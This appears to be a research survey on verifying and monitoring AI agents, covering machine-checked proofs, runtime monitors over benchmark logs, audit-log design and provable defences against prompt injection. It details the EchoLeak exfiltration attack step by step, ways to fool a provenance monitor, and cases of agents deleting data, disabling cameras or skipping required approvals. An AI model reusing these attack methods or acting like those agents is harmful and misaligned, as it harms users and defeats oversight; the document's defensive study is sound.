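$$\forall x:\;\; |x| < 64\ \mathrm{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the harness runs on } x \text{ and ends normally}$$

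The pipeline in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash on invalid memory accesses, which might otherwise go unnoticed. It then combines the program with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem automatically. Claude writes the proof, which is typically about 600,000 lines long, and a small, independent proof checker verifies it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

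If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. Claude could cheat by patching the library to do nothing, since it would then never crash. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for people to audit.

The project covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. Because the theorem covers all inputs up to the limit, it can't overfit to one bad input, as a patch for a single reported crash might.

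However, the harness can overfit to one way of using the library. Lim and colleagues show this with a small example library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, and the proof succeeds. But the read function limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of to what remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes beyond the end. The theorem is true, but it doesn't cover this memory bug because the harness never reads twice.

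The same gap probably exists in real libraries. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries that Anthropic and Theorem had verified and found that the harnesses used 22.1% of the available functions on average. Their new harnesses, which can make any legal sequence of calls, used 89.3%. It is much harder to prove things about the new harnesses because the library's state carries over from one call to the next, and Lim and colleagues released them as a challenge for others. The new harnesses also require work that fuzz tests had avoided, because somebody has to specify which sequences are legal, for instance that a program may read a stream only after opening it. Language models extracted the 234 ordering rules needed for the 29 libraries from code and documentation, and people then reviewed them.

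### Failures that don't crash

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. It notes that these bugs, which leave the program running, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In its account of an earlier search for security flaws, Anthropic says it concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and memory-checking tools make such flaws easy to confirm.

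The Replit deletion was an error of this kind. According to the agent, the command ran and the database carried it out. Someone could have used Anthropic and Theorem's method to prove that neither program would ever crash, but that proof would not have prevented the deletion.

Before anyone can prove that a program has no logic errors, someone has to choose which property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. A proof could show that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others, but proving one of these doesn't prove the rest.

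Sometimes an existing test or public standard already sets out what to prove. Some fuzz harnesses compress data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original, so a proof that such a harness never fails also proves that the compression loses nothing. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the October project, says that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its format.

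There is no such standard for which tables a coding agent may delete. But a few agent failures can be defined almost as generally as a crash, including a test credential that opens a production database and an agent that changes its own permissions. Developers could make the program stop with an error as soon as one of these occurs, as the memory checks do for an invalid access. They could then test for that error, or try to prove it can't occur, without specifying what the agent was trying to do. This wouldn't have helped with the email to Bob, because whether a calendar entry is private depends on whose it is and who is reading it.

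## What must be recorded before a property can be checked?

Under the approval rule for Lemkin's database, the agent may destroy production data only after the owner has approved it. Suppose an auditor has an accurate log of every command the agent ran but no record of approvals. The log shows a deletion, but the auditor can't tell whether the owner had approved it, and so can't decide whether the agent broke the rule, even though the rule is precise.

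In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a third verdict. A run can comply with a policy, violate it, or be undecidable from the record. They prove that if a policy depends on a field, such as who approved an action, and none of the relevant steps records that field, the policy is undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. Logging the commands in more detail would not help Lemkin's auditor.

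Part of a policy can often be checked even when the log is incomplete. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a smaller policy to check later. In one example, a hospital may send out health information only if either the patient has consented or the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. If the log shows that the recipient is not the patient's doctor, only the patient's consent remains to be checked.

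### Replaying recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how many useful rules existing agent logs can support. They took runs from three datasets published by other researchers, translated them into lists of events, and gave these to MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against rules about order and time.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to study prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. Its 629 security cases each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal, and ordinary code then inspects the environment to see whether the agent achieved either one. AgentDojo also includes runs without an attack, so Kekatos and colleagues could measure a false alarm rate, the share of legitimate runs on which a check fires.

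*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 483 attacks in which every tool call except the last looks harmless. In one example, an attacker with access to the user's account asks the agent to compress an important document, delete the "duplicate" original, and then clear out all ZIP files. Software wrote the conversation leading up to the last step, so these are not records of what an agent did on its own. STAC also can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, because it contains only attacks.

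*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agents at work, which people labelled safe or unsafe. It covers accidents as well as attacks. Of the records, 414 came from InjecAgent, the prompt injection benchmark, and the other 155 involve no attacker. In one of those, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too.

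Kekatos and colleagues sort policies into four kinds, which need different things from a trace.

| What the policy depends on | Example | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Never delete a file | The tool call |
| Earlier data | Pay only people who appear in the account's history | The payee, and where the history came from |
| Timing | Export data only within 24 hours of consent | Reliable timestamps |
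| The meaning of text | Never give unsafe advice | The text, and a judge able to interpret it |

MonPoly can check only the first three kinds.

### Five general rules

Kekatos and colleagues began with five rules that don't mention any particular product. The rule for destructive actions is

$$\Box\;\forall a.\;\bigl(\mathrm{destructive}(a)\;\rightarrow\;\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

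The square means "at every point in the run", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". So whenever the agent takes a destructive action $a$, an approval must already have occurred. The other four rules require the same for switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings.

| Dataset | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Legitimate or safe runs flagged |
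|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No such runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The rules do badly on R-Judge mainly because most of its unsafe records are unsafe due to the meaning of the text, for example when the agent gives bad advice.

The 29.3% false alarm rate has a different explanation. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals at all, so $\mathrm{approved}(a)$ is always false and the rule reduces to

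$$\Box\;\forall a.\;\neg\,\mathrm{destructive}(a)$$

This rule just forbids destructive actions. The other four also reduce to simple prohibitions, and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. In the banking environment, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs, because attackers and users both want to move money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this crude could pick out runs for a person to review but should not block actions automatically.

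The rates are uncertain. With only 123 legitimate runs, GPT-4o's actual rate of false alarms on such tasks could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%. The runs also come from an old version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Across the 22 models with published undefended runs, detection ranged from 48% to 92% and false alarms from 17% to 35%. Because nobody reran the agents, the replay can't show whether a blocked agent would find another route or whether a false alarm would have required more than a click from the user. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes one rule language for both recorded and live runs, which would make it easier to test the same rule both ways.

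### Turning tool calls into events

MonPoly checks only the events that a script records from the original runs. The script uses words in the tools' names to decide which tool calls count as destructive and which as approvals. An early version counted any name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. This also matched "slack", so whenever an agent invited someone to Slack, the script recorded an approval, which suppressed later alarms in that run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

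Even the corrected script chose the right class for only 87% of the 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand. Other reasonable ways of classifying the tools gave false alarm rates between 26% and 44% on AgentDojo.

Even a correctly matched name can be misleading. One STAC attack chain consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor did not flag the chain because it counted the third call as an approval, although the agent had made that call itself.

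Tool names would help even less with the Replit deletion. A coding agent typically runs `npm run db:push` through the same command-line tool it uses to list files. If that tool were called `execute_command`, the rule about settings would flag every command. If it had almost any other name, no rule would flag any of them.

The monitor itself is much more reliable. Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC chains with four monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and all four flagged the same 347 chains. But all four monitors used the output of the same script, so their agreement is not evidence that the script classified the tool calls correctly.

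### Paying a known payee

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which an agent makes the same three calls, to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier, and the money goes to an account that appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, an email contains a hidden instruction to pay someone, and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email. A rule that checks only the type of the last call gives the same result for both runs.

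A rule about earlier data can:

$$\Box\;\forall p.\;\bigl(\mathrm{transfer}(p)\;\rightarrow\;\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{known\_payee}(p)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the payee, who must have appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient of a payment. When this rule replaced the general one about moving money, false alarms on legitimate banking runs fell from 44% to 24%. Detection of successful attacks fell too, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

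The drop in false alarms for GPT-4o represents only 5 of 25 runs. It was also unusually large, since the median drop across the 22 models was 8 percentage points. The payee rule can only remove alarms that the general rule would have raised, so some improvement was almost guaranteed and only its size matters.

A 24% false alarm rate would still be hard to tolerate. If 1 banking run in 100 were an attack, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. Many people occasionally pay someone new, such as a new landlord, and this rule can't distinguish those payments from theft. The bank could ask the user to confirm each new payee, but then the monitor would need a record of the confirmation.

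### When attackers can write the history

The payee rule depends on provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data. In the first version, the monitor treated an account as known if it appeared earlier in text that looked like a payment record. But an attacker can write some of the text that an agent reads.

To test this weakness, Kekatos and colleagues took logs of attacks that the monitor had flagged and added text naming the attacker's account. When the text looked like a genuine record, the monitor missed 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged before. A similar rule, which allows email only to known contacts, failed in 99% of 203 runs. No model read the added text, so the change affected only the monitor's results.

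They then changed the monitor to treat an account as known only if it comes from the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. Text planted in an email isn't the result of such a lookup, and none of the altered runs evaded the monitor any longer. The change had no downside in these tests, because the monitor flagged exactly as many attacks and legitimate runs as before.

Without an attacker, the weak and strong versions performed identically, so a developer who tested them only on ordinary runs would have had no reason to prefer the strong one. The strong version would still fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or take over the tool that handles it. A genuine lookup also doesn't show that the payee is honest, since a transaction history may include a fraudster the user paid last year.

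Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this experiment to argue more generally that the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, should label the source of each result as the tool returns it. The monitor then doesn't need to trust any statement in the text about its origin.

### Does anyone get to approve anything?

AgentDojo's users have no chance to approve the agent's actions during a run, so better logging would not add any approvals to the record. Each run has one user message, which sets the task, and then the agent works alone until it finishes. One task is to pay the bill in a certain file. That request could count as approval of the payment, but it doesn't name the payee or the amount. The agent has to read them from the file, and an attacker may have written some of what it reads.

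Kekatos and colleagues therefore counted approvals in a fourth dataset, from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent's instructions require it to list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
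| User messages per run, on average | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Runs with an approval before the relevant action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

For STAC, the relevant action is the harmful last step, and an approval that comes after it can't prevent the harm. Users write something that sounds like permission in up to 14.5% of STAC's 483 chains, but only 3 chains have an approval before the last step.

τ-bench agents must always ask for approval before changing the database. They changed it in 88.7% of runs, and in about 41% of those the search found no approval. The agents may have broken the rule, or the customers may have agreed in words that the search didn't recognise. τ-bench's own scores can't show which happened, because they depend on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass without ever asking for confirmation.

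τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest building a dataset that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. This would be more useful than adding an approval field to AgentDojo, which would stay empty.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future datasets record twelve fields for every event. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

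| Fields | What they would help to check |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Consent was less than 24 hours old |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The agent, not the user, deleted the data |
| `object`, `recipient` | The approval covered this table or this payee |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | The payee's details came from the bank, not from an email |
| `approval_id` | A particular approval preceded the action |
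| `session_id` | The contact was known before this session began |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The table still has all its rows |

Approvals never expired under the approval rule for Replit. With timestamps, a rule can limit how long consent lasts:

$$\Box\;\forall o.\;\bigl(\mathrm{export}(o)\;\rightarrow\;\blacklozenge_{[0,\,24\,\mathrm{h}]}\,\mathrm{consent}(o)\bigr)$$

In a test by Kekatos and colleagues, the monitor MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after consent. They had to write their own logs for this test because none of the three attack datasets has timestamps. The test therefore shows that the monitor can apply such a rule, but not that the rule would catch real failures. *Maris* (2025) had already used the same logic and monitor for agents' privacy policies, with a one-hour limit in one example.

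They also argue that the fields are easy to record because the harness has all of them when the agent calls a tool. This is plausible for a payment tool, except for `state_after`, which is available only after the call returns a result. The fields are harder to record for a shell command such as `npm run db:push`, because the database would have to supply `object` and both states.

The twelve fields also leave out some events inside the harness. A log of tool calls would show that the OpenClaw assistant deleted its user's emails, but not when it lost the instruction it had been given. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose recording each time the harness condenses the history, saves something to memory, restores an earlier state or passes work to another agent. They would also count how often the agent has used each approval, because an agent that crashes and retries could otherwise make the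 same payment twice on one approval.

Shah and Kathrotia tested these records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. Using a standard-format log without lasting approval records led to false alarms on 35% of the legitimate runs and caught 23.3% of the faults. Using the full records led to no false alarms and caught 98.3%. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the records would reveal failures that nobody planned. The storage and time measurements are more useful. The records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one and running the simple checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

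Current guidance on logging is less specific about approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. A developer could log all of these and still not record a user clicking "approve", unless the click counted as an input.

### Can the log itself be trusted?

Someone could also change a log after the event. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit the log undetected. At the second, the system only adds entries and never deletes or reorders them. The third is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the later links. At the highest level, the system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without relying on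 the company that kept the log.

Few agent systems seem to have reached the upper levels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. Delay doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each tool call before it runs and signs the record, which typically adds 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a model usually takes to respond.

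Signing a log doesn't correct false entries or add missing ones. If the harness recorded an attacker's account as a known payee, the signed log would still contain that mistake. If Lemkin's team had sometimes approved changes by phone and the system hadn't recorded those approvals, an auditor who found no approval in the signed log couldn't tell whether the agent had broken the rule.

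## What can be proved about agents that read untrusted content?

The provenance records that help an auditor check a finished run can also help stop an attack during the run. Several research groups have designed agents that track where each piece of data came from, and some have proved that certain attacks cannot succeed against their agents. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a user's data, is a useful test of what such a proof has to cover.

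### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and giving them to a language model. Outsiders can't query it, but they can send an employee an email that it may later retrieve. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team at Aim Labs used this to steal data:

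1. The team worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. They repeated the instructions under headings about onboarding, leave and other office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve the email for many different questions.
3. When an employee asked such a question, the instructions led the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image.
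4. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed an alternative way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The data therefore reached the attacker's server without a click.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft deployed a fix in May.

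Ravia calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted instructions make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term describes the cause well, but a scope violation is hard to check for, because a trace doesn't show which instruction the model was following. The property "no request to an outside server contains data from internal documents" is easier to check, and one trace of EchoLeak is enough to refute it.

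### Why not forbid all influence?

The simplest guarantee would be that untrusted content never influences the agent. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from summarising a customer's email, because the summary depends on what the customer wrote.

Noninterference for private data is also too strict, as the scheduling assistant showed. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers a similar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Dongol points out that it would also be wrong to call this assistant insecure whenever it obeys an instruction in an email. If an outsider's email tells it to send the user's availability and it does, the outsider learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

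Researchers therefore try to control influence instead of banning it, usually with labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two standard kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. A public web page is untrusted and public, while a company database is usually trusted and secret. Anything computed from both is untrusted and secret.

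### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes data between them.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to message Bob, whose email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The program reads the channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.

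*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch. For example, hidden text in that data can't make the agent delete a file if the plan contains no deletion.

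The text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. CaMeL therefore also records the source of every value and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. A policy might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source. That would stop the attack but also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted source.

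CaMeL's designers argued that its design makes it secure, but left a formal proof to later work. Garby and colleagues have since found leaks in it. In a simplified version of one, a program sets the variable `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret. CaMeL then allows a later line that sends an email if `rich` is true, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An outsider normally can't add code to the program, but a carelessly written program could contain this pattern. Another leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks data. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

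The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even if each one follows its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to have job applicants' details summarised and sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the details to an outsider.

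Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. A developer who looked only at the 0.2% could easily have missed that the guarantee was broken.

### FIDES: let the model see only what it needs

A plan written in advance works best when the right steps don't depend on the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" is data dependent, because the agent has to find out what the tasks are.

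The FIDES system lets the model choose one step at a time. It labels every message in the model's conversation. Once the conversation contains anything untrusted, all of it counts as untrusted, and a policy engine refuses consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address.

A basic agent could soon do very little under these rules. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. If a user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of recent emails, a quarantined model can write the summary, and the main model can send it without reading it. When the main model needs information from the data, the quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for injected instructions.

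The guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy, covers secrets that the agent copies or transforms into a message, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent sends "1" if the user's private notes mention a merger and "0" if they don't. Both messages are public constants, so neither violates explicit secrecy, although the recipient learns about the merger. Costa and colleagues consider the guarantee sufficient against most practical injections. EchoLeak, for instance, copied the secret into a web address. Costa and colleagues also assume that users' messages, system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover a malicious tool that hides instructions in its description.

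With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, the benchmark from Debenedetti and colleagues, except two that FIDES's designers considered outside the policies' scope. With the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because it hides data.

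### The LLMbda calculus: prove it for every program

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus, the small agent programming language with a computer-checked security theorem, also covers leaks through choices. If a program makes a decision based on a secret, everything it does as a result counts as secret too, including sending "0" or "1". The conversation with the model also has a label. A program can ask about an untrusted document in a side conversation and then discard that conversation, so the document doesn't taint the main one.

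The theorem compares runs that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let $\mu(o)$ and $\nu(o)$ be the probabilities that the observer sees result $o$ under two different secrets. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a program may never finish or the interpreter may stop it for breaking a rule. The theorem guarantees that

$$\exists \omega:\quad \mu(o)\le\omega(o)\;\text{ and }\;\nu(o)\le\omega(o)\;\text{ for all } o,\qquad \sum_o \omega(o)\le 1$$

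If the program always finishes, $\mu$ and $\nu$ must be identical, so the observer learns nothing. A program that sometimes doesn't finish can leak the secret. Suppose it answers "yes" half the time under one secret, answers "no" half the time under the other, and never finishes in the remaining runs. This satisfies the condition, with $\omega$ giving each answer a probability of one half, yet any answer reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between the two distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, so the guarantee is strong for programs that rarely fail to finish.

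Programs can also endorse untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. For example, after a quarantined model assigns a category to an email, an agent might check that the category is one of a few allowed ones and then endorse it. Another theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, though it can, by design, weaken the protection against untrusted data.

To measure the drawbacks, Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, which runs its code on simulated data before running it for real. They compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times without an attack.

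| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL with policies | 38% | 38% |
| RANDORI | 75% | 65% |
| RANDORI without endorsement | Not tested | 54% |

With only 16 tasks, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The drop when CaMeL enforces its policies is much larger. Among the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 with them. On this benchmark, enforcing the policies prevented attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time, but it also prevented nearly half of the tasks from being completed that were completed without them. A determined attacker could succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks, though. RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data, so part of its advantage comes from looser rules.

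Attackers succeeded in 2 of RANDORI's 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking endorsement stops this attack, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill. The genuine bill and the altered file have the same label because both come from the same untrusted source.

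### Relative security: compare with an agent that ignores injections

Dongol's proposal avoids having to write down what each task may reveal. He compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same runtime monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. In simplified form, for every pair of secrets $s$ and $s'$,

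$$\mathrm{leak}_{\mathrm{real}}(s,s')\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{leak}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,s')$$

An agent leaks the pair if some attacker input would make what the attacker sees under $s$ differ from what the attacker sees under $s'$. The agent and the reference agent may need different inputs to leak the same pair. The calendar assistant is secure against the email that demands the user's availability, since a normal meeting request would make the reference agent reveal it too. If an email persuades the assistant to reveal a password reset code it also holds, the assistant isn't secure, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

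The definition can be too lenient. Suppose an assistant tells anyone whether their guess at the user's PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess gets different replies, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between them. The real agent then counts as secure even if an injection makes it send the whole PIN, although a normal reply reveals only whether one guess was right. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input must be chosen without knowing the secret, and the PIN example fails it.

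His most general result is about a "fence". Just before the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. The real agent can then differ from the reference agent only by attempting calls that the monitor silently refuses, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. The theorem covers every plan, provided that each injection is a single tool call, that whether the model obeys it doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers, and that the attacker can't observe timing. If the monitor removes the tools just after the first untrusted read instead, an injected call can run before the removal and reveal whatever is already in the agent's memory.

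The paper classifies 25 small example agents as secure or insecure. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified them. Two examples are relevant to approval rules like the one for Lemkin's database. If a user's approval covers the next email regardless of its content, an injected email can be sent under that approval instead of the one the user intended. Requiring approval of the exact text prevents this, but an attacker who can see when emails are sent may still learn something.

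When an agent isn't secure, the disproof includes two secrets and an attacker's message that gets the agent to reveal which one it holds. A developer can use these directly as a test.

Dongol didn't measure how many tasks agents complete under a fence, but a fence clearly blocks some legitimate ones. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading an email can't reply. This still satisfies the definition of relative security, because the reference agent can't reply either. A monitor that refuses every call always satisfies it too. Dongol also models a 2025 attack in which an issue on a public GitHub project contained instructions for an agent to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. A fence on pull requests stops the leak, but it would also stop the agent from proposing a genuine fix.

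### CaMeLoT: check the whole plan before running it

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce requirements about what should happen later. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, including every branch and an approximation of every loop. A model checker, a program that examines all possible paths through these states, then tests rules such as

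$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\mathrm{create\_ticket}\Rightarrow\mathbf{AF}\,(\mathrm{resolve}\vee\mathrm{escalate}))$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". The rule requires an agent that opens a security ticket to eventually resolve or escalate it. This is a liveness property, which a monitor can't enforce just by stopping the agent. CaMeLoT can check it because the plan already contains all the future steps. If a plan fails the check, the model checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

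The result applies to the plan, not to everything that happens when it runs. Even if a plan always ends by resolving the ticket, a run could stop halfway because a tool fails or CaMeL blocks a call.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team's agent and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often agents need it.

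CaMeLoT reproduces 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as checks on the plan. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a file. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, 51 of 97 tasks succeeded under CaMeLoT's checks and 49 under CaMeL's, but only 42 succeeded under both. Since CaMeLoT is meant to run before CaMeL, 42 is the better estimate for the two together. Plan repair was switched off for policy violations and might recover some tasks.

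### Does it matter who asked?

An instruction to delete a file could come from a user who is tidying up or from an attacker's web page. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that no inspection of the words alone can tell these apart. They judge each action against its context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, who has logged in, and who may access what. An action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

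- Task alignment: the agent is pursuing a goal that the user authorised.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves that goal.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information flows only where permissions allow.

In this framework, an indirect prompt injection must violate both source authorization (the agent follows an unauthorized source) and action alignment (the agent does something that doesn't serve the user's task). A broader definition that treated every instruction in a document as an attack would stop an agent from working through a user's to-do list.

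The argument applies well to Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup at a researcher's request, because Ash's owner could legitimately have given the same instruction.

The framework defines security but doesn't enforce it. To apply it, a monitor would have to identify which input caused the model to act and what goal the model was pursuing. Siu and colleagues use idealised functions for both tasks and acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. These functions would have to determine, for example, whether the calendar assistant is following its user's standing instruction or a stranger's email.

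### Which failures would these guarantees have prevented?

| Failure | What would have prevented it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Labels or a fence that also control image loading | A fixed plan alone |
| Private data published on GitHub | A fixed plan with no pull request, or a fence on pull requests | A fixed plan that already includes a pull request, without labels |
| Payment directed by an altered file | Labels without endorsement, which also block genuine bills | A fixed plan, or labels with endorsement |
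| Ash's deletion for a stranger | A check that the request came from the owner | Any guarantee that treats whoever is chatting as the trusted user |
| Replit deletion | A CaMeLoT rule requiring approval, if the plan shows the deletion | CaMeL's fixed plan, or a proof about leaks |
| False summary caused by injected text | None of these guarantees | All of them |

A fixed plan wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could have leaked the secret while following the plan "find relevant documents, write an answer, show it" exactly. The model that wrote the answer had read both the attacker's email and the private files, and it put the secret into a link. Dongol's theorems wouldn't have applied to Copilot as Microsoft had deployed it either. They hold only if showing the user a reply has no effect an attacker can see, and he names loading an image as an effect that would break this assumption.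 If Microsoft had treated image loading as a tool, a fence could have switched it off whenever Copilot read an outside email. Employees would have lost some pictures in their answers, which seems a minor loss.

The Replit deletion involved no untrusted content, so most of these guarantees would not have covered it. CaMeLoT could in principle require approval before a deletion, but a coding agent usually chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check. Injection was rare among the harms that Wang and colleagues recorded in the wild, so defences against untrusted content would have prevented only a small share of them.

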